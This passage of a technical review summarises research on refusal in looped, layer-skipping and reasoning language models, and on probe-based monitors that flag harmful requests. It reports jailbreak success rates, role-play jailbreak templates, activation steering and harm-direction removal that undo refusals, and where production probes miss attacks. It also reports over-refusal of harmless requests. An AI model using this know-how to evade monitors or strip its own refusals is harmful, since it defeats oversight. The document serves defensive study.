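Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, found a much less orderly pattern. They tested the released Ouro models on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks that three automated methods had written for particular numbers of loops. The table gives the share of prompts that received harmful answers:

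| Model and prompts | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, plain | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B, jailbreaks | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B, plain | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B, jailbreaks | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

Wang, Qi and colleagues found that more loops made the models less safe against jailbreaks. *Running Fewer Loops* reports the opposite for a jailbreak template that asks the model to play an immoral character. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's harmful compliance with that template rose from 71.7% at four loops to 83.0% at one. The studies used different attacks, judges and versions of Ouro. Wang, Qi and colleagues also did not filter out broken text, so their rates of harmful help at one loop may be low because the model could not write a useful answer. That probably doesn't explain the rise from two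 loops to three in the smaller model.

The loop study contains evidence that later loops can turn a correct response into a wrong one. The researchers took Ouro-1.4B's recorded answers and chose the best number of loops for each prompt in hindsight. This gave a refusal gap of 0.896 with an average of 1.52 loops, compared with 0.712 when every prompt got four (both before filtering). The hindsight score is higher, so some prompts must have received the right response with fewer loops and the wrong one with four. But some of the results chosen this way may be right by chance, so 0.896 overstates how often the model had settled on the right response by then.

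### Does a shortened network show when the intact one decides?

A model that stops refusing when layers are skipped may still decide early when all its layers run. Each layer learned to work with the usual output of the layers before it, so skipping some gives the next layer input unlike what it received in training, and refusal might fail because of this mismatch. FlexiDepth was trained to save computation while preserving answer quality, so its router may also have learned to skip processing that matters for refusal but rarely for ordinary tasks.

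The single-layer results suggest that mismatch is not the whole explanation. If skipping a layer generally ruined refusal, most of the 170 unchanged refusals should have disappeared. Restoring layer 18 or 20 also helped far more than restoring layer 23, which suggests that particular computations matter. Part of the advantage of layers 18 and 20 may come from their position, because restoring a lower layer also repairs the input to every layer above it.

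In Ouro, the mismatch should be smaller. Zhu and colleagues trained the model to predict the next token after every loop, so the output step had learned to use a two-loop state. But *Running Fewer Loops* describes safety training at a single depth, so the model could produce fluent text after two loops without having learned to express refusal at that depth.

Stopping after two loops is much like applying the logit lens halfway through, except that the model writes its answer from that intermediate reading. Both methods miss a decision to refuse that the full model stores in a form only later loops turn into words.

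The researchers used ordinary models as a control for the general effects of lost computation. They removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each with 28, and compared the share of the refusal gap that survived with the share of maths accuracy:

difference = D(shortened)/D(full) − accuracy(shortened)/accuracy(full)

| Model | What ran | Maths kept | Refusal gap kept | Difference (95% interval) |
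|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 of 4 loops | 40% | 16% | −0.24 (−0.43 to −0.05) |
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 of 4 loops | 55% | 36% | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.02) |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 of 4 loops | 65% | 56% | −0.09 (−0.25 to 0.07) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 of 28 layers | 63% | 89% | +0.27 (0.08 to 0.47) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27 of 28 layers | 51% | 81% | +0.30 (0.06 to 0.57) |

The ordinary models lost maths ability before refusal, while the looped models tended to lose refusal first. Ouro's lost refusals are therefore not just a general effect of too little computation. The evidence for the looped models is weaker than this pattern suggests, because only one of the three intervals excludes zero.

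The comparison is also uneven. With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B gave coherent answers to only 35% of harmful prompts, whereas Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave them to 99% with half its loops removed. With half its layers removed, Qwen solved almost no maths problems, didn't help with harmful requests and didn't distinguish them from harmless ones. Because an ordinary model breaks when it loses layers, the control cannot show what a working one would do at half depth.

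An independent experiment supports the order in which ordinary models lose these abilities, but makes refusal look less robust. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models kept at most 7% of their maths scores, and their refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. Dhoka and colleagues detected refusals by looking for set phrases near the start of an answer, so some of the lost refusals may be broken text rather than harmful help.

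Mismatch is hard to rule out as an explanation for the effects of large cuts, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the effects of single-layer changes. In Llama-3-8B, layers just above the middle can still determine whether the model refuses, at least for some disguised requests. The loop results are weaker evidence about when the full model chooses whether to refuse. They show that, in the smaller Ouro models, an answer read out at half depth is less safe than one read out at full depth.

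### Making refusal survive a shorter run

Li and Harris trained their own router, SafeDepth, to avoid the skips that lead to harmful answers. It can skip any of Llama's 32 layers, and it takes into account the token, the layer and whether the model is in prefill or decoding. The model's original weights don't change. When the router skips a layer, a small adapter approximates that layer's output, and the model still stores the information that later tokens need for attention.

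The router first learns to save computation without making ordinary answers worse. Li and Harris then trace harmful answers back to particular routing decisions. They change the decisions at one layer for the whole prompt and generate the answer again. If the new answer is safe, they look for single tokens at that layer where changing the decision is enough to make the answer safe. They then train the router to favor the changes that worked. These changes can add or remove computation, because restoring some layers had made FlexiDepth less safe.

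This second stage cut harmful responses on WildJailbreak from 46.80% to 30.21% and refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 15.20% to 4.00%. Maths accuracy fell by about one percentage point. SafeDepth is safer than FlexiDepth and does less computation, but its harmful-response rate is still more than three times the full model's 8.33%.

Two repairs that required no retraining failed in looped models. Ouro's built-in rule for stopping early gave harmful and harmless prompts almost the same number of loops, with average differences of at most 0.058. Choosing one number of loops for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones also helped little, even when the researchers supplied the correct labels. The depth needed for a refusal varies from one harmful prompt to the next.

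Training at random depths worked better. The researchers trained small sets of added weights on the same refusals, general instructions and maths problems. In the standard version, they corrected the model's output only after the final loop. In the other, they picked a loop at random for each example. On Ouro-1.4B, this gave:

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused, 1 loop | Refusal gap, 1 loop | Refusal gap, 2 loops | GSM8K accuracy, 4 loops |
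|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.0% | 0.264 | 0.565 | 78.3% |
| Final loop only | 86.5% | 0.118 | 0.539 | 80.0% |
| Random loop | 58.5% | 0.399 | 0.701 | 78.3% |

Both kinds of training cut the model's compliance with harmful requests to about 1% at one loop, but standard training did so by making the model refuse almost everything. Random-depth training preserved more of the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. This held when the training was repeated with three random seeds, although average maths accuracy at full depth in those runs was 75.0%, slightly below the original model's. Training therefore partly determines the depth at which Ouro can refuse selectively.

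After standard training, Huginn-0125's harmful compliance was 3.1% at 32 loops and 19.4% at four, while random-depth training kept it at or below 4.0% at every depth tested. The improvement is less impressive than these figures suggest, because random-depth training made the model better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests only at one and two loops, where most answers after standard training were broken text. At one loop, the refusal gap was 0.003 after random-depth training and −0.194 after standard training, so even with random-depth training the model barely distinguished the two kinds of request. At two loops, the gaps were 0.119 and −0.050. From four loops upwards, random-depth training gave the smaller gap, for example 0.379 compared with 0.453 at four.

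Safety training at every depth does not always help. Wang and colleagues trained Ouro models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, averaging the training signal over all four loops. Jailbreaks succeeded 21.9% of the time against Ouro-1.4B, compared with 21.1% when the training covered only the last loop. Their own method, SafeBridge, which gives later loops separate adjustable parameters and labels each training answer as safe or unsafe, lowered the rate to 4.6%. However, when run with two loops instead of four, the model refused 51.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, up from 6.0%.

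## Whether reasoning models settle refusal before they reason in words

The experiments so far mostly measured how far up the layers a model settles on refusing. With reasoning models, we can also ask how much reasoning they write before they settle. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) could usually predict from the first reasoning token whether a model would refuse. But in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that one model can refuse or answer the same request depending on what it happens to write while reasoning. These findings are compatible if the request determines how likely a refusal is, and the reasoning affects the outcome only when the model could easily go either way.

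### Depth and token order

A model passes every token through all its layers, so "early" can mean a low layer or a position near the start of the text. In Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, "sorry" first ranks top at layers 22 to 23, as already described. Howard and colleagues also tracked the seventh token, a word such as "cannot", in ten of those refusals. In nine of the ten, it first ranked top at layers ranging from 19 to 27, so a word that comes later in the text can rank top at a lower layer than an earlier word.

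Ri and colleagues' result is evidence of early commitment only in token order. They read the first reasoning token at the final layer, so their result can't show whether the middle layers had already fixed the outcome.

A chat model that doesn't reason first has to choose by its first answer token, because its first words already begin an apology or an attempt to help. A small test in *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) fits this. For 11 of the 14 unsafe requests that a medical model refused, signs of concern appeared while it was still reading the request. Signs of refusal clustered at the start of its answers. A reasoning model, by contrast, may choose before it reasons, while it reasons, or when it starts its answer. Inserted reasoning reversed decisions in GPT-OSS-20B, and refusal seemed to build up over the generated text in Sarvam-30B.

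### The first few words of a chat model's answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. They took 330 harmful requests with prewritten harmful answers and compared the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B before and after safety training. The probabilities differed much more at the first few tokens of the answer than at later ones.

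Qi and colleagues took base models, which had no safety training, and began their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% in the Gemma one. The base models could already continue a refusal, so safety training mainly had to supply the opening. The safety-trained models often continued a harmful answer once it had begun.

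Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training concentrates on the first tokens of a refusal. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, training corrects that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. After "I cannot", the rest of a refusal is already likely, so training on the later tokens changes the model less. Their proof assumes that p comes close to 1, but in two Llama base models it levelled off at around 0.5. The correction is then still about half its maximum, so this mechanism should weaken training on later tokens but not come close to eliminating it. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also attribute the pattern to how training corrections are spread across token positions.

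Later work shows that developers can change this pattern. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the log-probability of each token in a harmful answer. Its method raised the average reduction at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and then a decision token before it responds, and the effect of training peaks near the decision token. The model may keep detecting harm after the point where it would normally refuse. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), as a harmful answer continued, harm became easier to read from the activations at inserted control tokens.

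### Predicting the outcome from the first reasoning token

Ri and colleagues tested four open-weight reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 6,750 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Each model wrote its reasoning and a final answer. Four safety classifiers judged only the final answer, which counted as a refusal if at least three classified it as one.

The researchers then took the final-layer activation at the first reasoning token, reduced it to its 100 main directions of variation and trained a linear probe to predict the refusal label. They scored every prompt with a probe trained on other prompts. The AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, apparently with harmful and harmless prompts scored separately, since the scores for both together are higher:

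| Model | Probe AUROC, all prompts | AUROC from the first word alone | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 0.499 | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.949 | 0.500 | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.897 | 0.515 | 47.3% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.939 | 0.601 | 26.5% | 44.9% |

(The last two columns use a smaller set of 2,885 harmless prompts.)

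The first word alone predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activations. Probes at earlier positions did poorly over most of the prompt but improved sharply near its end. Some improvement was inevitable, because a model halfway through a request has not processed the rest.

When harmful and harmless prompts are scored separately, a probe that detects only harmfulness has little basis for predicting refusals. A probe could still use differences between the collections the prompts came from. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless prompts in one collection, 43% in a second and 3% in a third. A rough calculation from these rates gives an AUROC of about 0.67 on those three for a probe that uses only the collection. That is well above chance, but too low to explain most of the result.

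Early prediction does not work for every choice a model makes. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that decides whether to act or abstain. Through the first three quarters of the model's reasoning, the probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as predicting from the input text alone. It reached 0.976 only at the end, where the probe may have detected a decision the model had just written down.

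### Does the outcome change after the first fifth of the reasoning?

To see what the rest of the reasoning contributes, Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning texts per prompt and cut each to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each shortened text. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, then

V = the average of 4q(1 − q)

V is 0 if the eight answers to each text all agree, and it would average 0.875 if the answers were random coin tosses. In all four models, V was below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning, and it fell further with longer texts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point.

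The measure supports a narrower conclusion because it compares the eight answers with one another, not with the answers the model gives after its full reasoning. A text that led to eight refusals after 20% of the reasoning and eight harmful answers after all of it would score zero both times. For questions with correct answers, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes how likely the model is to be right if it stops now from how likely it is to be right if it continues. Ri and colleagues' measure concerns the answer the model would give if it stopped.

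Their other tests show that reasoning does change some outcomes. They ran each prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without. The majority result changed for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests when they reasoned, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Reasoning therefore made these models more or less compliant in general, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

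Whether a model refuses can also change near the end of its reasoning. Ri and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues (2025) found that many poorly aligned reasoning models keep a strong refusal signal through most of their reasoning and lose it just before they answer.

### What "locked" means

Reasoning texts sometimes appear to change direction, for example from a safety concern to a plan to help. To test whether such changes matter, Ri and colleagues took four reasoning texts for each of 500 prompts. Three language models labelled each sentence as neutral or as leaning towards refusal or compliance. Between 15% and 34% of the texts switched from one leaning to the other at least once.

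For each switch, the researchers cut the text just before the new stance and sampled 100 final answers. They called the outcome locked if at most 5 or at least 95 of the 100 were refusals. By this standard, the outcome was already locked before 72.8% to 76.6% of the switches. They then sampled 100 more answers with the switch included in the text. In 71% to 92% of cases, the refusal rate did not change significantly.

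A locked outcome can still change, because "locked" describes only the answers the model would give at that moment. If 2 of 100 answers are refusals before a switch and 60 are afterwards, the switch counts both as locked and as having a significant effect. Comparing answers before and after each switch gives better evidence that most wavering does not affect the outcome. Mislabelled sentences may make even this evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, since a switch that exists only in the labels should have no effect. The three labelling models all agreed on just 64.4% of sentences.

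A minority of switches did matter. Among those with a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

### One request, several reasoning texts

Yamaguchi and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate the effect of the request from the effect of the reasoning. They gave four models 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts and sampled five reasoning texts for each prompt, then five answers for each text. A language model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

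For each prompt, they calculated the standard deviation of all 25 scores, and the average standard deviation within each group of five answers that shared a reasoning text. If the reasoning influences the outcome, the second number should be smaller. Averaged over prompts, the results were:

| Model | Spread over all answers | Spread with the reasoning fixed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
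| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Part of this reduction comes from the smaller sample. A rare outcome that would appear among 25 answers is often absent from five, so the spread of five answers is smaller on average even if the reasoning has no influence. If every answer independently had a 5% chance of full compliance and otherwise refused, the expected spread would fall from about 0.18 with 25 answers to 0.09 with five. The averages for the first three models are therefore weak evidence. When answers can only fully comply or refuse, this effect can't reduce the spread by more than about 60%, so it does not explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B.

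Individual prompts give much stronger evidence. In both the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B, Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts where the answers varied widely overall but hardly at all once the reasoning was fixed. For one request, three reasoning texts always led to refusal and two always led to full compliance. If the reasoning had no influence, this pattern would appear in fewer than one prompt in a million. All five texts started from identical activations at the end of the prompt, so those activations did not determine the outcome.

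### When the opening sentence decides

Yamaguchi and colleagues then located the point where the outcomes diverged. For 32 of these prompts in each of the two models, they cut the reasoning off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. Unlike with Ri and colleagues' shortened texts, the model could finish reasoning before it answered.

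In the distilled Llama model, the spread fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole text. Opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to different outcomes. For one request, an opening that described someone asking the question gave an average compliance score of 0.00 over 15 runs, while one that treated the question as the model's own gave 0.98. The same openings gave 0.13 and 1.00 in the distilled Qwen model. Other openings led to mixed outcomes, so the first sentence did not always settle the result.

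The difference between the models may come from their training. DeepSeek made its two distilled models by training existing models on about 800,000 texts from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning and no documented safety training of their own. They may have learned to imitate the form of deliberation and to associate certain openings with certain endings. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason explicitly about a safety policy and rewarded it for safe answers. But the models also differ in size and design, and Yamaguchi and colleagues traced only one distilled model sentence by sentence. Qwen3-8B is also distilled, but its outcomes varied much less than those of the DeepSeek models.

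### A refusal signal that drops as reasoning begins

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three distilled DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. For each layer, they derived a refusal direction from the chat model, then measured how far the activations at each token extended along it, averaged over the layers. This refusal signal was partly similar in both kinds of model while they read harmful requests. At the first generated token, when the reasoning models start to reason, it stayed high in the chat models but dropped in the reasoning models.

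To compare the drops, let S(t) be the signal at token t, with t = −1 for the last prompt token and t = 0 for the first generated one. If G(t) is the chat model's signal minus the reasoning model's, then

R = [G(0) − G(−1)] / the average size of the four signals involved

Across 100 harmful requests per pair, R averaged 189% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

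Yang, Yu and colleagues call this drop "onset refusal collapse" and argue that it contributes to unsafe answers. Much of the drop may instead reflect the opening word. A chat model starts an apology at that token, while the reasoning models nearly always start with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refuse. The refusal direction came from attention heads that influence the choice between "Sure" and "I" as the first word, so a model that opens with "Okay" should score low whether or not it later refuses. The distilled Llama model's signal also dropped on harmless requests.

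The first token still has a large causal effect. Forcing the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety" cut the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama model, and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding the refusal direction at the first token, without changing any words, cut the rates to 7.4% and 15.0% respectively. The second result is better evidence that the internal state at that point matters, because the word "Safety" may work just by giving the model a topic to reason about.

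Ri and colleagues also examined the distilled Llama model and found that refused and answered prompts were easy to separate at the first reasoning token. This is consistent with the drop in the refusal signal, because the signal can fall for every request but fall less for some than for others.

### How a predictable outcome can depend on the reasoning

Suppose a model receives 100 requests. It always refuses 30 and always answers another 30. For each of the remaining 40, it begins with one of two equally likely sentences, and that sentence determines whether it refuses or answers. On average, it refuses 50 requests and answers 50.

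Now suppose that a perfect probe reads the odds of refusal at the end of the prompt: 100%, 0% or 50%. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways to pair a refused request with an answered one. The probe ranks 2,100 of these pairs correctly and ties on the other 400, where both requests had even odds. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is

(2,100 + 200) / 2,500 = 0.92

This falls within the range that Ri and colleagues report, even though the reasoning determines 40% of the outcomes. If the opening sentence comes in the first fifth of the text, V would also be zero from then on. Their results therefore fit a model in which the prompt determines the probability of refusal, the first sentences settle the uncertain cases, and most of the later text follows from the earlier text.

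The share of uncertain cases varies by model. If every prompt in Yamaguchi and colleagues' set had either a certain outcome or even odds, the overall spread in scores would mean that about 9% of prompts had even odds for GPT-OSS-20B and 43% for the distilled Llama model. These figures are rough because the scores also vary with answer quality.

A consistent outcome also does not prove that the reasoning was unnecessary. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could make its decision while reasoning and still reach the same one every time, just as someone who works through a sum reliably gets the same answer.

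### Changing the text and the internal state separately

To separate prediction from causal influence, researchers can change the reasoning text while leaving the internal state alone, and change the state while keeping the text. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, came close to this with the distilled Llama model. They chose 100 harmful requests that the model refused and steered its activations away from refusal. They also saved the reasoning that the model wrote under steering and reused it without steering. The table gives the share of requests that the model then answered:

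| Reasoning text | No steering during the answer | Steering during the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 39% |
| Written under steering | 48% | 94% |

Changing only the text reversed almost half of the refusals, changing only the activations reversed more than a third, and changing both reversed nearly all of them.

The 48% may overstate the effect of steering on the text. The researchers selected requests that the model had refused after one particular reasoning text, and Yamaguchi and colleagues' results suggest that the model would have complied after some other texts even without steering. When Yang, Meier and colleagues removed the reasoning and steered the model, it answered 70% of the requests. They take this as evidence that the original reasoning reinforced refusal, but they do not report how often the model complied without either reasoning or steering.

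Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied decisions to call a software tool, which a probe could often read before the reasoning began. They steered models before the reasoning and then let them write freely. This reversed 7% to 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the new reasoning often justified the reversed choice. The early state therefore influenced the decision, but because the models wrote freely after steering, the experiment cannot show whether it did so directly or by changing the text.

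A cleaner experiment would use natural reasoning texts for requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Researchers would first swap a text that led to refusal with one that led to an answer, leaving the prompt's activations unchanged. They would then keep each text word for word and replace the prompt's activations with those from a matched harmless request. The replacement would have to cover every token of the request, because the model can attend to any of them while answering. If only swapping the texts changed the outcome, the reasoning would be determining the decision. If only replacing the activations changed it, the model would have already made its choice before writing the reasoning.

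## What early signals offer to monitors and to defences

A monitor is useful if its reading is early and accurate, even if it doesn't show why the model refuses. A probe can score a request during prefill, before the model writes anything, so the developer can block the request or send it to a slower check. A harm probe can also flag requests that the model represents as harmful but still answers, such as the 62 of 200 harmful prompts in Li and Harris's study of layer skipping.

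Reading a middle layer adds little to this advantage. The last layer also processes the prompt before the first word appears, so a probe at half depth saves at most half of one forward pass. The choice of layer matters more for what the probe can detect.

### Forecasting harm and forecasting the response

How well a harm probe predicts refusal depends on how consistently the model refuses requests it represents as harmful. Suppose a probe detects the harm in every harmful request, but the model refuses 90% of the plainly harmful ones and only 40% of the disguised ones. The probe then predicts refusal well for the plain requests and poorly for the disguised ones.

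A probe trained to predict the response avoids this problem, but its accuracy depends on which layer it reads. Before the layer where the model settles its response, the probe has to predict what the later layers will do. It may succeed on ordinary requests, which those layers process predictably, and fail on an unusual request that they process differently.

The depth at which such a probe becomes reliable probably differs between models. Llama-3.1-8B seems to settle refusal at an earlier layer than OLMo-3-7B, so a probe at the middle layer would have to predict more of the later computation in OLMo-3-7B. Even in the closely related Llama-3-8B, later layers can change the outcome for some jailbreaks. Researchers could test this by training a response probe at every layer and trying it on requests where removing one of the later layers changes the model's answer.

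### How many alarms are correct

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so most of an accurate probe's alarms can still be false. Let s be the share of requests that are harmful, h the hit rate (the share of harmful requests that the probe flags) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless requests that it flags). Then

share of alarms that are correct = s·h / [s·h + (1 − s)·f]

Assume one million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe flags 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only 8.7% of its alarms are correct. Other assumptions give very different results:

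| Harmful requests | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |

Raising the probe's hit rate to 100% would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 9.1%. Blocking every flagged request would therefore mostly block harmless users, but the probe could still select requests for a check that uses more compute. Suppose a second classifier confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 2% of the false ones. Then 855 of the remaining 1,055 alarms (81%) are correct, and the second classifier has run on only 1.1% of the traffic. But the two stages together miss 145 harmful requests, while the probe alone misses 50. The second stage would also help less if it tended to make the same mistakes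 as the probe.

### A detector that follows harm through the layers

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, built a detector that uses the harm signal at every layer. For each layer ℓ, they computed a harm direction from labelled prompts:

v(ℓ) ∝ S(ℓ)⁻¹ [μ(harmful, ℓ) − μ(safe, ℓ)]

Here μ is the average activation of a group at the last prompt token, and S(ℓ) measures how much activations vary among prompts with the same label. Dividing by this variation gives less weight to differences that have little to do with harm. The harm score at a layer is the cosine similarity between v(ℓ) and the prompt's activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts scored near zero up to about layer 8, then rose steadily to about 0.4 or more in the late layers. Scores for harmless prompts did not rise steadily.

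The detector, HERALD, reduces this curve to seven numbers, including its final height, its total rise, the share of steps where it rises and the first layer where it passes a threshold. A very small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the prompt. This adds negligible computation, but HERALD needs the score from the last layer, so it can act before the model produces its first word, but only after every layer has run.

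Mohammad and Bayazıt compared HERALD with guard models, which are separate language models that classify requests from their text. They measured F1, which combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are correct (100 is perfect):

| Detector | Average F1 on eight collections | F1 on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo2-7B | 89.3 | 98.4 |
| HERALD on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 95.8 |
| HERALD on Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 94.3 |
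| HERALD on Qwen3-8B | 84.7 | 92.1 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 87.8 | 96.4 |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 84.4 | 96.9 |

The HERALD paper states that HERALD beats every guard model on WildJailbreak regardless of which model it reads, but the paper's figures show this only for OLMo2-7B. HERALD's training data also shares a source with WildJailbreak. On 412 prompts chosen to differ from the training data, its score on OLMo2-7B fell to 95.7, less than a point above the best guard model.

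The shape of the curve adds only a little information beyond its final score. On OLMo2-7B, the final score alone gave an average F1 of 87.8, and a version limited to layers 11 to 21 reached 87.1. Most of the useful information is therefore available about two-thirds of the way through the layers. But random directions gave 79.9, so much of the performance may come from broad differences between the two sets of prompts.

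Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that the curve helps with jailbreaks because their intent becomes clear gradually. Yet in Llama, jailbreaks passed the threshold at layer 7.4 on average, compared with layer 14.2 for direct harmful requests. The distinctive wording of jailbreaks could explain this early signal, as it could in Zhou and colleagues' study.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of traffic. For Llama, it averaged 1.2% over seven collections of harmless prompts, but it was zero for code and school maths and 5.3% for Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. If real traffic resembled Alpaca, 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful, and the monitor caught 95% of those, only 1.8% of its alarms would be correct.

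### Removing the harm signal at one layer

To test whether models use this signal, Mohammad and Bayazıt removed the harm direction at a single layer while two models answered 200 jailbreak prompts that they would normally refuse. They chose the layer where the harm score rose most steeply, typically between layers 14 and 18 of 32, and compared it with an early and a late layer:

| Harm direction removed | Llama-3.1-8B, refusals | OLMo2-7B, refusals |
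|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Layer 4 | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Layer of steepest rise | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Layer 30 | 88.0% | 86.5% |

The fall of about 34 percentage points is good evidence that the harm direction influences refusal in the middle layers, though removing a random direction of matched size would have been a useful control. The small effect at layer 4 is less informative because harm scores are still near zero there, so the intervention removes almost nothing. The result at layer 30 is more informative because the signal is strong by then, yet removing it changes few answers. This suggests that the harm signal has had most of its effect by layer 30, but its influence could end anywhere between the middle layers and that point.

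Around 60% of the responses were still refusals after the removal, so Mohammad and Bayazıt go too far in concluding that the model's safety behaviour is determined in the middle layer. Other directions may also support refusal, or later layers may recover the harm signal from other tokens. The result in Llama is compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's layer sweep.

### Probes that developers run on real traffic

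Anthropic's earlier safeguard against jailbreaks used separate language models to check requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that this increased the compute needed to run the main model by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses less compute. Its first stage is a linear probe used to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

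The probe reads the activations at every layer and keeps scoring while the model writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, as a trial alongside normal operation. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal, or fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated. This low rate does not show that the flags were correct. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct.

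The probe needs little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The full system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as running a single language-model classifier on every exchange.

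Testers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the system and found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. The rate for the previous generation was 0.019. One case is too few to establish an improvement, because it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028.

The probe performed worse when it read fewer layers. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, attacks succeeded least often, about 1.4% of the time, when the probe read every layer. The probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, so a two-stage system using both is less vulnerable to shared mistakes. However, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

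Google DeepMind's probes rely on an earlier reading. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the prompt, and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared their selected probe with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier:

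| Test | Selected probe | Simple probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Missed, short attack requests | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed, attack requests in very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
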